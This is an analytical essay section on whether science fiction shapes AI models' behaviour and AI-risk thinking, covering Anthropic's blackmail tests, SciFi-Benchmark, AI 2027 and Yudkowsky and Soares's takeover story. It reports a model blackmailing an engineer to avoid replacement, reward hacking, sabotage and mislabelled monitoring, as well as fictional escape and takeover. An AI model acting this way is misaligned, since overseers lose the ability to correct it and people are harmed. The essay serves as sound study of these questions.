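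Both collections worked much less well than the ordinary synthetic documents, even though the rewritten fiction contained more text than the documents did at that stage of training. The researchers call these negative results. The second collection helped somewhat when they told the model to answer as the being in the stories.

They offer several explanations. Much of a novel is scenery, plot and other characters, so less of it is about how an AI should behave. A model, at least a small one, may also fail to generalize from a kind companion on a raft to a decision about whether to deceive its developers. And the documents, unlike the stories, described situations very similar to those in the test. The comparison therefore can't show that training on fiction works less well than training on an essay with the same content. It also concerns good AI characters, so it isn't direct evidence about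 the effect of *The Terminator*.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

The claim about science fiction that received the most attention came from Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where the model learned from emails that another system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose him. In some versions of the test it did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

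A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical version of the same post, gave an explanation in three steps:

1. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of chats, and hardly any of it had the model using tools such as email by itself.
2. In the blackmail test, the model therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would.
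3. It had "most likely" learned what to expect of such an AI from science fiction.

The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good. When the researchers put a smaller model through a reduced version of the safety training, its rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon stopped falling. They also changed the name of the AI in a related test, in which it can sabotage cancer research. The model Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that safety training had improved one character and left the others much as they were. (It still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.)

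For the third step, the researchers had a model write stories about AIs that follow the principles in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. None of the stories was about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misbehaviour. In a larger experiment, a mixture of stories and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to such documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

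This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, at least when developers write them for the purpose. It is weak evidence that other stories made the behaviour bad, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. In Anthropic's own results, the most efficient remedy contained no stories. It was 3 million tokens of chats in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the model gives a thoughtful answer, and it worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues are also unsure what makes the stories work. They think it matters that many of the stories show characters setting boundaries or handling criticism calmly, but they say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

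None of these experiments removed science fiction from the pretraining data, so nobody knows what the blackmail rate would have been without it. News reports made the link between the stories and the blackmail sound more certain than that, much as repetition exaggerated the claim about Biden and *Mission: Impossible*. Leistner (2026) presented the stories as the cause in the headline *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) also quotes a broader statement in which Anthropic blames "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which includes newspaper articles, research papers and LessWrong posts as well as fiction.

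Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, with no blackmail. Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, so its score is weaker evidence than those of the later models. A model that scores well may also still be misaligned in some situations. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Evans described a model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It generally behaved well but became misaligned when a prompt mentioned the sea.

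### Other explanations of the same behaviour

A model's misbehavior might also come from post-training. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) cites an Anthropic experiment in which models learned to cheat on their training tasks and then became misaligned in other ways. When the researchers added a line to the instructions saying that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misalignment fell by 75–90%.

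The researchers think the model had learned from pretraining that systems that cheat also tend to be bad in other ways, so when it learned to cheat, it took on those other traits too. If so, the effect required both the association from the pretraining text and the training tasks that triggered it. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that rewards in post-training were probably not the main cause of the blackmail, since misbehaviour kept falling during that stage.

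The blackmail could also come from the situation itself. One model's stated reasoning in the test was that it had a goal, being replaced would stop it pursuing that goal, and the affair gave it a way to prevent the replacement. This is ordinary means-end reasoning, which any system good at planning might produce without having read about HAL. But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, just as the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments named causes that had not affected them.

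Models have also read about many human blackmailers in crime novels and court reports. A prompt that mentions an affair and then a threat strongly suggests blackmail, whether the character reading the emails is an AI or a human. To separate these explanations, researchers could replace the AI in the prompt with a human employee who is about to lose his job. If the model wrote blackmail just as often for him, stories about AI would be a less likely source.

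Some bad behaviour by AI systems doesn't resemble a film plot. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of models from several developers that had sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels in AI monitoring and coached whistleblowers. Sabotage has many precedents in fiction, but few if any famous films seem to show a computer mislabelling data.

### SciFi-Benchmark

If models picked up their behavior from stories in any simple way, a model that has learned a story well should endorse what the machines in it do. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), by Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind, contains some evidence on this, though they built it to test models and to write rules for robots. It draws on 824 works in which an AI or robot makes an important decision, including films, television series, novels and scientific books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

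The procedure relied on a language model's memory of the works:

1. The model recalled the key moments in each work and what the machine decided.
2. It turned each moment into a question about a similar situation, without the characters' names.
3. It wrote alternative decisions, good and bad. The result was 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.
4. It also wrote rules of conduct from the stories, then looked for problems in each rule and amended it.

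Three people labelled answers to 51 of the questions, which came from six works, including *2001*, *The Terminator*, "Runaround" and *Superintelligence*. The main scores use the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The fictional machines' decisions matched the human labels 21.2% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched them 79.4% of the time without any rules, and up to 95.8% with a constitution.

The improvement from the rules is probably smaller than it looks. Without a constitution, the researchers asked the model whether an answer was desirable. With one, they asked whether the answer violated the constitution, which they say is an easier question. Asimov's original Three Laws scored 91.0%, the same as a constitution that contained only an instruction to do what is best for humanity. After one round of amendments by the model, the Three Laws were among the constitutions that scored 95.8%,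 which is nine more correct answers out of 189 than the original laws.

The researchers also told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad, to see whether the rules would still hold. Its score fell to 23.3% without a constitution and to 45.0% with the amended Three Laws, but it scored 92.3% with a set of 128 rules taken from science fiction and amended ten times. That set is more than 300,000 characters long, so the people meant to review it would have to read the equivalent of a short novel. Constitutions based on science fiction also did well on the ASIMOV Benchmark, which draws mostly on real scenes and injuries.

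The model had learned these stories well enough to reconstruct their plots, but it usually rejected what the machines in them did. This is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which models copy what they read. It is only weak evidence against the version in which models learn characters, because a model can classify HAL's behaviour as bad and still write HAL's lines when a prompt calls for them. The benchmark measures judgments about written answers, but agents often cause hazards that they have identified.

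The fictional machines' low score doesn't predict how real ones will behave either, because writers need something to go wrong. The researchers acknowledge that fiction may draw attention away from the duller problems real robots will have. But a model can understand what people would want without having that as its goal, so they go too far when they treat their model's understanding as evidence that the paperclip maximiser is unlikely.

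One of their side results bears on Anthropic's explanation. The researchers had a model tag the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common were misinterpreted instructions (14.8%) and utilitarian calculation (14.6%), while self-preservation made up only 5.1%. If models copied the average machine in fiction, they would misunderstand orders far more often than fight for survival. However, these figures depend on one model's memory and labels, and the few machines that fight for survival include the most famous ones.

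### The experiment that historians can't do

Researchers can apply all six tests to a model, and some of them work much better than they do for a person.

| Test | A novel and a person | A body of text and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Order in time | The dates of the book and of the idea | The dates of the text and of the training |
| Access | Letters, diaries, citations | A search of the training data, if the developer allows it |
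| Specific resemblance | A shared detail or mistake, found by luck | A detail that researchers invent and add to the text |
| Rival sources | A list of whatever else the person is known to have read | Filters that remove other sources, though never completely |
| Record made at the time | A letter or draft | Records of the training. The model's own account is weak evidence |
| Difference made | A guess, based on what the person and others did | A second model, trained without the text |

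The last test is decisive in both cases, and researchers can measure the answer for models. Tice and colleagues measured the effect of writing about AI in general and found that it affects what small models choose. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of claims about Claude. Neither study isolated the effect of science fiction about dangerous AI. That would require training one model on the news, forum posts and research papers without the science fiction, training a second on everything, and giving both the same post-training.

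Such an experiment would still measure the effect of the genre, not of any one work. If researchers removed only *2001*, they would probably find no difference, since parodies, reviews and later stories repeat what HAL does. This wouldn't show that the film had no influence, because many of those texts might not exist without it. Historians have the same difficulty when an idea has several sources, any one of which would have been enough to produce it.

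The results don't carry over to people, who read far less and learn from it differently. Someone who read a novel every week for fifty years would get through about 340 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what each of Tice and colleagues' small models trained on. That person would also learn from experience outside books. In training, a model is adjusted to predict nearly every word it processes, while a reader can stop halfway through a novel and reject what it says.

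The hypothesis about models also concerns a different kind of influence. Developers train a model to play an AI, so stories about AI describe the part it has to play, whereas an engineer who reads about HAL won't be asked to act like HAL. Historians want to know whether the story gave her an idea. The experiments with models instead measure how often a kind of behaviour occurs in thousands of answers, and even a perfect experiment on human readers would give only an average. If a hundred physicists had read Wells and a hundred had not, a difference between the groups would show that the novel affected some of its readers, but not that Szilard was one of them.

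## Stories that AI safety writers write and cite

People who work on AI safety also write stories for human readers and cite other people's stories in their essays. They usually explain what a story is for, so readers have less need to guess whether it came before the idea. It is harder to judge how much the argument depends on the story.

The best-known recent example is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published online in April 2025. OpenBrain, an invented American company, automates coding and then AI research. China steals one of its models. During 2027 the company's AIs go from automated coding to superintelligence, and staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research. A committee of officials and company representatives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the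 "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer design, which works.

### How the forecasts and the story fit together

The AI 2027 team wrote its scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from over 100 people. Scott Alexander, who announced the project in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to rewrite the text in a livelier style, and the team credits him with the fun parts.

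They had some reason to trust the method. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, had written a similar scenario in August 2021. According to the AI Futures Project, that scenario correctly predicted, more than a year before ChatGPT, sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. It also got many things wrong, and the authors chose which predictions to list.

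*AI 2027* is only partly an illustration of forecasts made before it was written. Eli Lifland, a co-author, described the process in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). The team estimated future computing power early and copied the numbers into the story. They also listed hypotheses about what goals the AIs would have and gave the story's AIs the most likely one. But they worked out their forecasts of when AI would take off, and how fast, late in the project, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland says these forecasts mainly explain the team's reasoning. The story therefore illustrates the computing forecast, but the team had largely settled on 2027 before they finished the calculations that support it.

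The year 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median guess when the team started writing, but by publication his median was 2028. The team defended 2027 as the most likely single year, which can be true even with a later median if many of the other possible dates are much later.

Lifland told Filan that a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument and gives other people something specific to disagree with. His team's scenario got far more attention than they expected, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios people wrote, even though the team had offered prizes for them.

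Like Vinge, the authors also learned from a story they couldn't write. They tried for a while to write a happy ending in which making the AIs safe takes longer than two or three months, but they couldn't make the international politics believable. Their failure is weak evidence about the world, because people who already expect a race may be bad at imagining how one stops. But in an essay, they could have recommended a longer pause without noticing that they didn't know how governments would agree to it.

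### Marking a story against events

The scenario *AI 2027* includes many numbers so that people could check it later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from AI Futures Project, estimates that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, but the best model reached 74.5%. It predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for OpenBrain, its fictional leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It placed OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the real leaders were at most two months apart.

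The story's takeoff begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after about 32 months (21/0.65), at the end of 2027. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they put the start in mid-2028.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first. A plain average of the predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. One of the graphs they had published, which showed the length of coding task that AI systems can complete, also contained an error. The actual length had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve and 1.04 times the pace of the corrected one.

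*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, raised the authors' estimate to between 70% and 90%. The new estimate is not quite comparable with the earlier one because it leaves out some of the old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The authors thought their chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well. They considered the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss because they had seen no sign that China had merged its AI projects.

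*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* is a self-assessment, though its spreadsheet is public. A larger problem is that the numbers concern AI capabilities and revenue, while the plot depends on the systems' goals, so accurate numbers would not show that the story is right about the rebellion. A comment under the LessWrong post makes the same distinction and adds that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

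The authors were much less sure of the rebellion's details than of the trends. Lifland told Filan that they saw perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would have the particular goal they have in the story. The deaths in 2030 are probably what readers remember best, but when the story was written, many of Lifland's co-authors thought it only close to 50% likely that misaligned AIs in control of the world would kill everyone. Lifland himself thinks it less than 50% likely, because keeping people alive would require very little of the AIs.

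### What the vice-president read

J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who had just interviewed Kokotajlo, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Asked whether the government could pause AI development if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, and wondered what would happen if America paused and China did not.

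*SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* quotes the exchange and argues that people take the scenario as a recommendation, and as a warning about China more than about unsafe AI. The AI Futures Project had written that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". But Vance's reading fits the plot, in which China steals the model and the main argument for racing on is that China is close behind. Vance could equally have got his worry about China from other politicians, who had talked about competition with it for years. His remark shows that he had access to the story and was willing to discuss a pause, but not that the story changed his mind about China or a pause.

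The authors had tried to write a forecast, but other people still linked it to fiction. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a newspaper column from the week of publication, called it a "detailed fictional scenario". In his introduction to *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) asked when Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, would be fully operational. He also mentioned Skynet to Vance.

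According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's next long essay does make a recommendation, which is to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. By then Kokotajlo also had real events to use as illustrations. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he told a subcommittee about the swarm of AI agents, "about a thousand strong", that had attacked the company Hugging Face that summer, and asked the senators to imagine swarms hundreds of times larger inside the AI companies.

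### The takeover story in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a takeover story in the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which secretly copies itself out of the company's computers, acquires money and human helpers, and releases a virus that causes cancers. People hand more and more of the economy to AI in the hope of cures, and eventually Sable no longer needs them.

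The argument comes before the story, and goes roughly like this:

1. Developers grow an AI by training it, and do not choose its aims line by line.
2. The aims it ends up with will therefore differ from the ones they wanted.
3. A superintelligence with such aims would have uses for the matter and energy that people depend on, and people could not stop it.
4. People would not get a second try.

None of these steps refers to Sable, so the argument doesn't depend on the story. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can't predict the route, only where it ends, just as someone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. The story mainly helps with the third step. Many readers doubt that a program without hands could kill anyone, and one possible route is enough to answer the claim that there is none. The story doesn't show that this route is likely,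 because Yudkowsky and Soares decided that each of Sable's plans would succeed.

The story also makes it easy to overlook the assumption that Sable becomes dangerous quickly, before anyone has had much practice with slightly weaker systems of the same kind. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the argument needs such a leap in ability and that the book hardly defends it. If abilities grew slowly, developers might make their mistakes on machines that could not yet kill everyone, and the fourth step of the argument would be much weaker.

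Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events will follow their plot, so nothing that happens before the ending can count against their story. *AI 2027*, by contrast, gives dates and figures that can be checked. Ten months later, its writers reported that real progress was about a third slower than in the story.

### Amodei's use of Banks and Contact

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is wary of science fiction and cites it often. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), an essay about what AI might do for the world if things go well, he lists "sci-fi" baggage among the things he wants to avoid. He thinks that a futuristic tone makes people take claims less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. (The essay's title comes from a poem by Richard Brautigan.)

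At the end, however, Amodei turns to Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988). The hero comes from the Culture, a generous and free society run largely by benevolent machines. He visits a cruel empire that chooses its rulers by an elaborate game, in which the way people play reflects their values. He beats the emperor at it. Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are a winning strategy even under rules made for ruthless people.

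Most of the essay doesn't depend on Banks's novel. The essay's forecasts about medicine, for example, rest on how laboratories work and how long clinical trials take. But for the claim that fairness and cooperation tend to win, it offers little support besides the novel, a blog post by Scott Alexander and the saying about the arc of the moral universe. The novel isn't evidence for the claim, because Banks decided who would win. It is also an imperfect example, because the Culture is far more powerful than the empire and the Culture's machines have manoeuvred the hero into the match. Amodei uses the novel as an illustration, but he has hardly argued for the claim it illustrates, so a reader who enjoyed the novel may accept the claim too easily.

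Dario Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI, "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), opens with a scene from the 1997 film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. In the scene, an astronomer who may be sent to meet aliens says she would ask them how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei then discusses five kinds of risk, and nothing in that discussion depends on the film. Sagan had already used the phrase in his nonfiction book *Cosmos* (1980), when estimating how many civilisations last long enough for anyone to hear from them.

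Several section headings in the essay also come from fiction. The section on AI systems that escape control is titled "I'm sorry, Dave", which HAL 9000 says when it refuses an order, and the one on jobs is titled "Player piano", after Kurt Vonnegut's novel about automation. Both headings use fiction only as a source of titles. In the first of those sections, Amodei also suggests that models trained on stories about AI rebellions might come to expect themselves to rebel. This point treats the stories as a possible cause of behaviour, so it doesn't depend on whether they are plausible.

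Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published the same month, tells the model that it is a new kind of entity, which can be different from humans, from stereotypes and stories about AIs, and from earlier AIs. Engineers who say that their robot is nothing like the Terminator are usually reassuring the public, but Anthropic is addressing a system trained on these stories, in case it models itself on their characters. Experiments so far have only partly answered whether models do that, and if they don't, the statement is unnecessary but harmless.

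### Fictional evidence and the good-story bias

AI safety writers were warning one another about stories long before these essays. In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), Yudkowsky complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people usually replied by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Some said they meant the film only as a starting point. Yudkowsky answered that this does harm too, because people who start from the Terminator tend to adjust their picture of AI only slightly, when they had no reason to start there at all.

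He also pointed out that storytellers can't express uncertainty, and illustrated this with a scene in which a man boarding an alien spacecraft carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. The scene is unreadable as an adventure, but a forecaster ought to think this way. *AI 2027* has the same difficulty and deals with it by including two endings and putting the probabilities in supplements.

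Nick Bostrom described a related error in his 2002 paper "Existential Risks". If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the likelihood of whatever makes a good story. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity dies out without warning and nothing replaces it. Such an ending may be more likely than heroes fighting off robot soldiers, but few people would pay to watch it. He advised readers to give more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. He also thought this correction might raise estimates of the total risk of extinction, because people forget to count the boring ways humanity could die out.

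Added detail makes the problem worse. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, even though its scenario couldn't happen unless the first group's did too.

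Adding details to a scenario about AI can make it easier to picture but less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a 20% chance of losing control of an AI system within some period. If it does, there is a 50% chance that a rival's theft of the system caused the accident, so the chance of both is 10%. If both happen, there is a 40% chance that an engineer had warned of the danger in a leaked memo, so the chance of the whole story is 4%. The full story sounds the most like news, but it is one-fifth as likely as the loss of control alone.

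A realistic scenario should contain some surprises, even though the author will nearly always pick the wrong ones. Lifland gave Filan the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The improbability of a story's details is a reason not to plan for them, but it is not much of a reason to dismiss the kind of event the story is about.

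### The objection that AI risk is science fiction

People who call AI risk science fiction often mean only that it sounds silly. A more careful critic might argue as follows:

1. Many people who worry about AI read the same novels when they were young, and some chose the work because of them.
2. Those novels made certain dangers easy to picture, above all a single machine mind that outwits its makers, and left others out.
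3. These people now hire, fund and review one another, so a danger that is missing from their reading has few people to raise it.
4. Their agreement about which dangers matter most is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) makes much of the case for this version, which doesn't deny any particular danger. Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, accepts that science fiction has inspired generations of engineers but thinks it can also limit their thinking by "canonizing certain concepts regardless of their validity" at the expense of alternatives. He adds that scholars of existential risk prefer to think about AI and give less attention to better-documented calamities, and that they overlook differences of power and interest among people living now.

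In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that when people in Silicon Valley imagine a superintelligence that pursues one goal and consumes everything in its way, they are describing a company without restraints. He thought they see this danger in a machine because they are too close to their own industry to see it there. If he is right, the story draws attention away from the businesses that tell it.

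Some evidence supports the first step, such as Yudkowsky's account of reading Vinge, but the later steps are mostly conjecture. The obvious test would be to compare the risks listed by researchers who grew up on science fiction with those listed by researchers who did not, but nobody seems to have done this. Some of Grba's criticisms are also mistaken. He writes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* does not explain how a superintelligence would emerge, but a whole chapter surveys possible routes. He also objects that a program would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom argues that control over resources would be useful for almost any purpose.

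AI safety writers have also described disasters that would make poor films. In a 2019 post, "What Failure Looks Like", the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that catastrophe would probably not take the stereotyped form of a malicious machine that surprises its makers. In the first of his two scenarios, machines get steadily better at pursuing whatever people can measure, such as reported crime or quarterly profit, and people slowly lose the ability to steer towards anything else. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of 29 research directions, Critch and Krueger (2020) include economic displacement among the dangers, along with people becoming enfeebled by relying on machines. E. M. Forster had described that kind of dependence much earlier in "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people rely on a machine for everything and die when it breaks down.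 Someone who draws on only a few works of science fiction might miss such risks, but the genre as a whole includes them.

Critch and Krueger write that existential risk from AI first became popular as a science fiction trope, which put some academics off the subject. When they wrote, they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length, and they proposed more analysis as the remedy. If they are right, the association with fiction led academics to write too little about these risks, though it may also have made enthusiasts too confident about a few of them.

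The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and other dangers, has encouraged new fiction about AI by sponsoring a competition for imagined futures with friendly AI and helping to run another for television scripts. Emilia Javorsky, a director of the institute, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every article about its early work on AI came with a picture of a Terminator. "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," she says. More varied stories would help with the narrowness that Grba describes, but not with good-story bias. Judges choose the winning script for its quality as a script, and a hopeful future can be as unlikely as a frightening one.

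### When an idea's origin matters

The usual reply to the objection is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how a scientist arrives at an idea from how she justifies it to others, and only the justification has to meet the standards of science. The reactor of 1942 would still have worked if Szilard had copied the chain reaction from Wells. Someone who rejects Good's argument for an intelligence explosion because it resembles a magazine story hasn't identified which of its steps is wrong.

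The reply is correct, but only for ideas that someone has justified. Much of what people believe about advanced AI rests on a sense that one outcome is plausible and another far-fetched. If that sense comes from films, whose writers would have shown the same thing whether or not it was likely, it is no evidence either way. Someone who learns this should return to whatever they would have believed without the films, rather than conclude that the outcome is false.

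The origin of an idea also matters when people cite agreement as evidence for it. Suppose that five experts say a sudden takeoff is likely, and that each is twice as likely to say so if it's true as if it's false. If the odds start at 1 to 10, five independent opinions multiply them by 2⁵, or 32, which gives a probability of about 76%. If four of the experts took the opinion from the fifth, the five opinions count as one, and the probability is about 17%. If they all took it from a novelist who chose it for the plot, the probability may not change. The same calculation applies to opinions from a shared textbook or teacher, including those of sceptics who learned from the same professors that machines can't think.

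A researcher might believe that an intelligent machine will resist being switched off because she saw HAL do so in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If a sceptic shows that this is where her belief came from, she has a reason to look for another argument. She may find that a machine can't finish a task once it is switched off, so almost any task gives it some reason to stay on. The sceptic then has to answer that argument, regardless of where the belief came from.
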